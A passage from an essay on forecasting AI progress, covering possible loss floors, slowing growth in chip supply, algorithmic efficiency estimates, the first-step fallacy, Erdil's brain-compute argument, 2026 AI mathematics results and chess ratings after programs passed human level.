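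The floor also depends on the method and the kind of data. Changing either may change L0 as well as a and b. This happened in speech recognition when deep neural networks replaced older methods that seemed to have reached their limit.

The latest data show no sign of a floor in text prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI had tested on samples of its own code. The models' log-perplexity, a standard measure of L, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Near a floor, we would expect the decline to slow. But the faster period had lasted only months, and a much larger training run or a better method could cause a sudden drop even if a floor were close. The figures also come from one company's code, so they don't show how low the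 error could go on other kinds of text.

### Slower growth in computing power

AI progress could also slow down if its inputs grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies are still adding more computing power each year than the year before, and 2023 was unusual because the success of ChatGPT had set off a rush to buy chips. Epoch AI saw some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

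The slowdown should eventually force the largest training runs to grow more slowly too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation they use has grown about fivefold a year, and would be about 3,000 times today's level by 2030 if this continued. But if new capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year and the largest run takes up 2% of it now, the largest run five years later would need 64%.

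Better algorithms partly make up for this, because they get the same results from less computation. The report cites a 2024 study that put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. If we assume threefold, effective computing power grows 18-fold a year with sixfold growth in chips, and 7.5-fold with 2.5-fold growth. A hundredfold increase then takes 2.3 years at the slower rate instead of 1.6. If algorithms keep improving at the assumed rate, a forecaster should push back the date of parity by less than half of the remaining wait.

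Estimates of that rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold a year for matching abilities that another model already has. A commenter on the post objected that most of the effect came from a few inefficient models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, which would make almost any later model look efficient. Ho and colleagues compared models with similar training budgets and found a median gain of about 0.4 units of capability a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models overall. Their individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6, so the result suggests only roughly that most progress would have happened without larger budgets. It is consistent with IT之家's report that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less.

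However, algorithms may improve more slowly if computing power does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms over ten years, but the gain in small runs of 10^16 operations may have been only 20-fold. The gains also came from very few ideas, and nobody can predict when the next major one will come. In training runs at the scale of 2023, switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which language models use today, accounted for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale.

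Researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this in a model where the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. In that model, if growth in computing power fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, time horizons would take roughly twice as long to double. But time horizons have grown faster since 2024, while growth in chip sales has slowed. This isn't a clean test of the model, since the computing power that AI companies use for research may not follow worldwide chip sales, but it is a reason not to assume that a slowdown in chips means a slowdown in AI.

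METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI's help with research may be part of the explanation. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that AI was speeding up the work but that it was hard to tell by how much. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

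### Steps that may not lead to the goal

Even with unlimited computing power, AI could still be improving at the wrong things. The first-step fallacy is the mistake of assuming that progress on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus's brother compared it to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon. Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in a 2021 paper, where she pointed out that people had called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 steps towards general intelligence. If narrow and general intelligence don't lie on one continuum, a program can keep improving at chess without getting any closer to being able to run a school.

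Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, explains why this mistake is so easy to make. The full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Engineers couldn't learn how self-driving cars handle rare situations, such as people putting traffic cones on their hoods, until the cars could drive well enough to encounter such situations. The essay also noted that the tests AI was passing were similar in that they needed no background a new employee would lack, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without revising. Passing many such tests might therefore repeat one achievement without bringing AI closer to succeeding at different kinds of work.

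This was a fair description of the tests, but the obstacle didn't last as long as the essay suggested. Its author doubted that larger versions of the same models would manage long, creative work with many revisions, and expected AI with general human abilities to take decades. GPT-6 Astra can now finish software tasks that take a person a working week. The essay may have been right that size alone wouldn't be enough, since reinforcement learning contributed a great deal, but developers took only a few years to find what else was needed.

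### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also distrusts trends, but thinks they usually lead forecasters to expect too little rather than too much. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do left out answering questions, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

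Erdil accepts that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do passably. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, so he starts from what the human brain needs to learn them. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so their brain has performed about 10^24 operations, a number that the largest training runs passed around 2023. AI companies also have as much training data as a person sees, at least for most tasks, but they don't have a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

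To estimate when they might find one, Erdil uses evolution as an upper limit, since it found the brain's algorithm with at most 10^45 operations. People had so far used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between that total and 10^45. If the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three more powers of ten out of about 15, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but adds that the real chance should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

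The brain is a physical object that performs every task people can do, so no law of nature prevents a physical system from reaching human level. But the 10% figure is little more than a guess, because it assumes without support that all powers of ten are equally likely. If the upper limit were 10^38 instead of 10^45, the same calculation would start from 38% instead of 20%.

Erdil's argument about which tasks AI will master first is easier to test. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve scientific reasoning, so people are probably much less efficient at science than at walking across a cluttered room. He therefore expected scientific work to be more exposed to automation than other forecasters did, some of whom had treated a job's need for scientific skills as a sign that language models would struggle with it.

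### Mathematics in 2026

The past year's results in mathematics bear on several of these arguments. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe it as a problem that had stumped experts for 80 years in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. Mathematicians also use AI in ordinary research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some of that rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit they use it.

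The May result rules out a strict imitation limit. A majority vote among mathematicians couldn't have produced the disproof, because none of them had one. The model must have combined existing ideas in a new way or learned from trying things and checking them, and it probably did both.

The result also counts against the charge of a first-step fallacy, at least within mathematics. In 2021, AI failed almost all the competition problems in MATH. Within five years, it had gone from those problems to Olympiad gold medals to an open conjecture. Progress on school competitions did lead to progress in research, though in 2021 someone could reasonably have doubted that it would.

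But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a proof can be checked line by line and a model can practise on endless problems. Dreyfus thought the obstacle was common sense, and disproving a conjecture about points in a plane doesn't require much of it. In Stanford HAI's comparisons, robots still failed at most simulated household chores, and the best model misread about half of the clocks. Erdil predicted that abilities would arrive in roughly this order. Mitchell had also warned that things people find easy can be the hardest for machines, so the pattern fits her view too. Erdil and Mitchell disagree about whether mastering those harder tasks is only a matter of time, and a result in mathematics can't settle that.

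### Chess after 2006

If a limit exists, there is no obvious reason for it to lie exactly at human level. Human chess skill depends on how fast neurons fire, how much a person can remember and how many years they can practise, none of which restricts a computer.

Chess programs kept improving just as fast after they reached the level of the best human players. According to AI Impacts, the best program's rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year, slightly faster than in the half-century before. The highest human rating by then was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the Elo formula, a player with that rating would score about 2 points in 100 games against the 2020 program, although the comparison is approximate because programs get their ratings mostly from playing each other. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on how well chess can be played. The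 human level wasn't fixed either, since top players have learned from the programs.

AI can't surpass people at some tasks because people already do them perfectly. Two careful adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, and a computer can't do better than that. But people are far from perfect at most work, so it would be a coincidence if AI stopped improving exactly at their level.

By the same reasoning, a small gap is more likely to close than a large one. Suppose a forecaster knew only that a chess program would stop improving somewhere between its current rating and 3,558, and thought every rating in that range equally likely. A program rated 1,500 would have a 66% chance of stopping before it reached Garry Kasparov's 2,851. A program rated 2,700 would have only an 18% chance, because most of its remaining range lies above Kasparov's rating.
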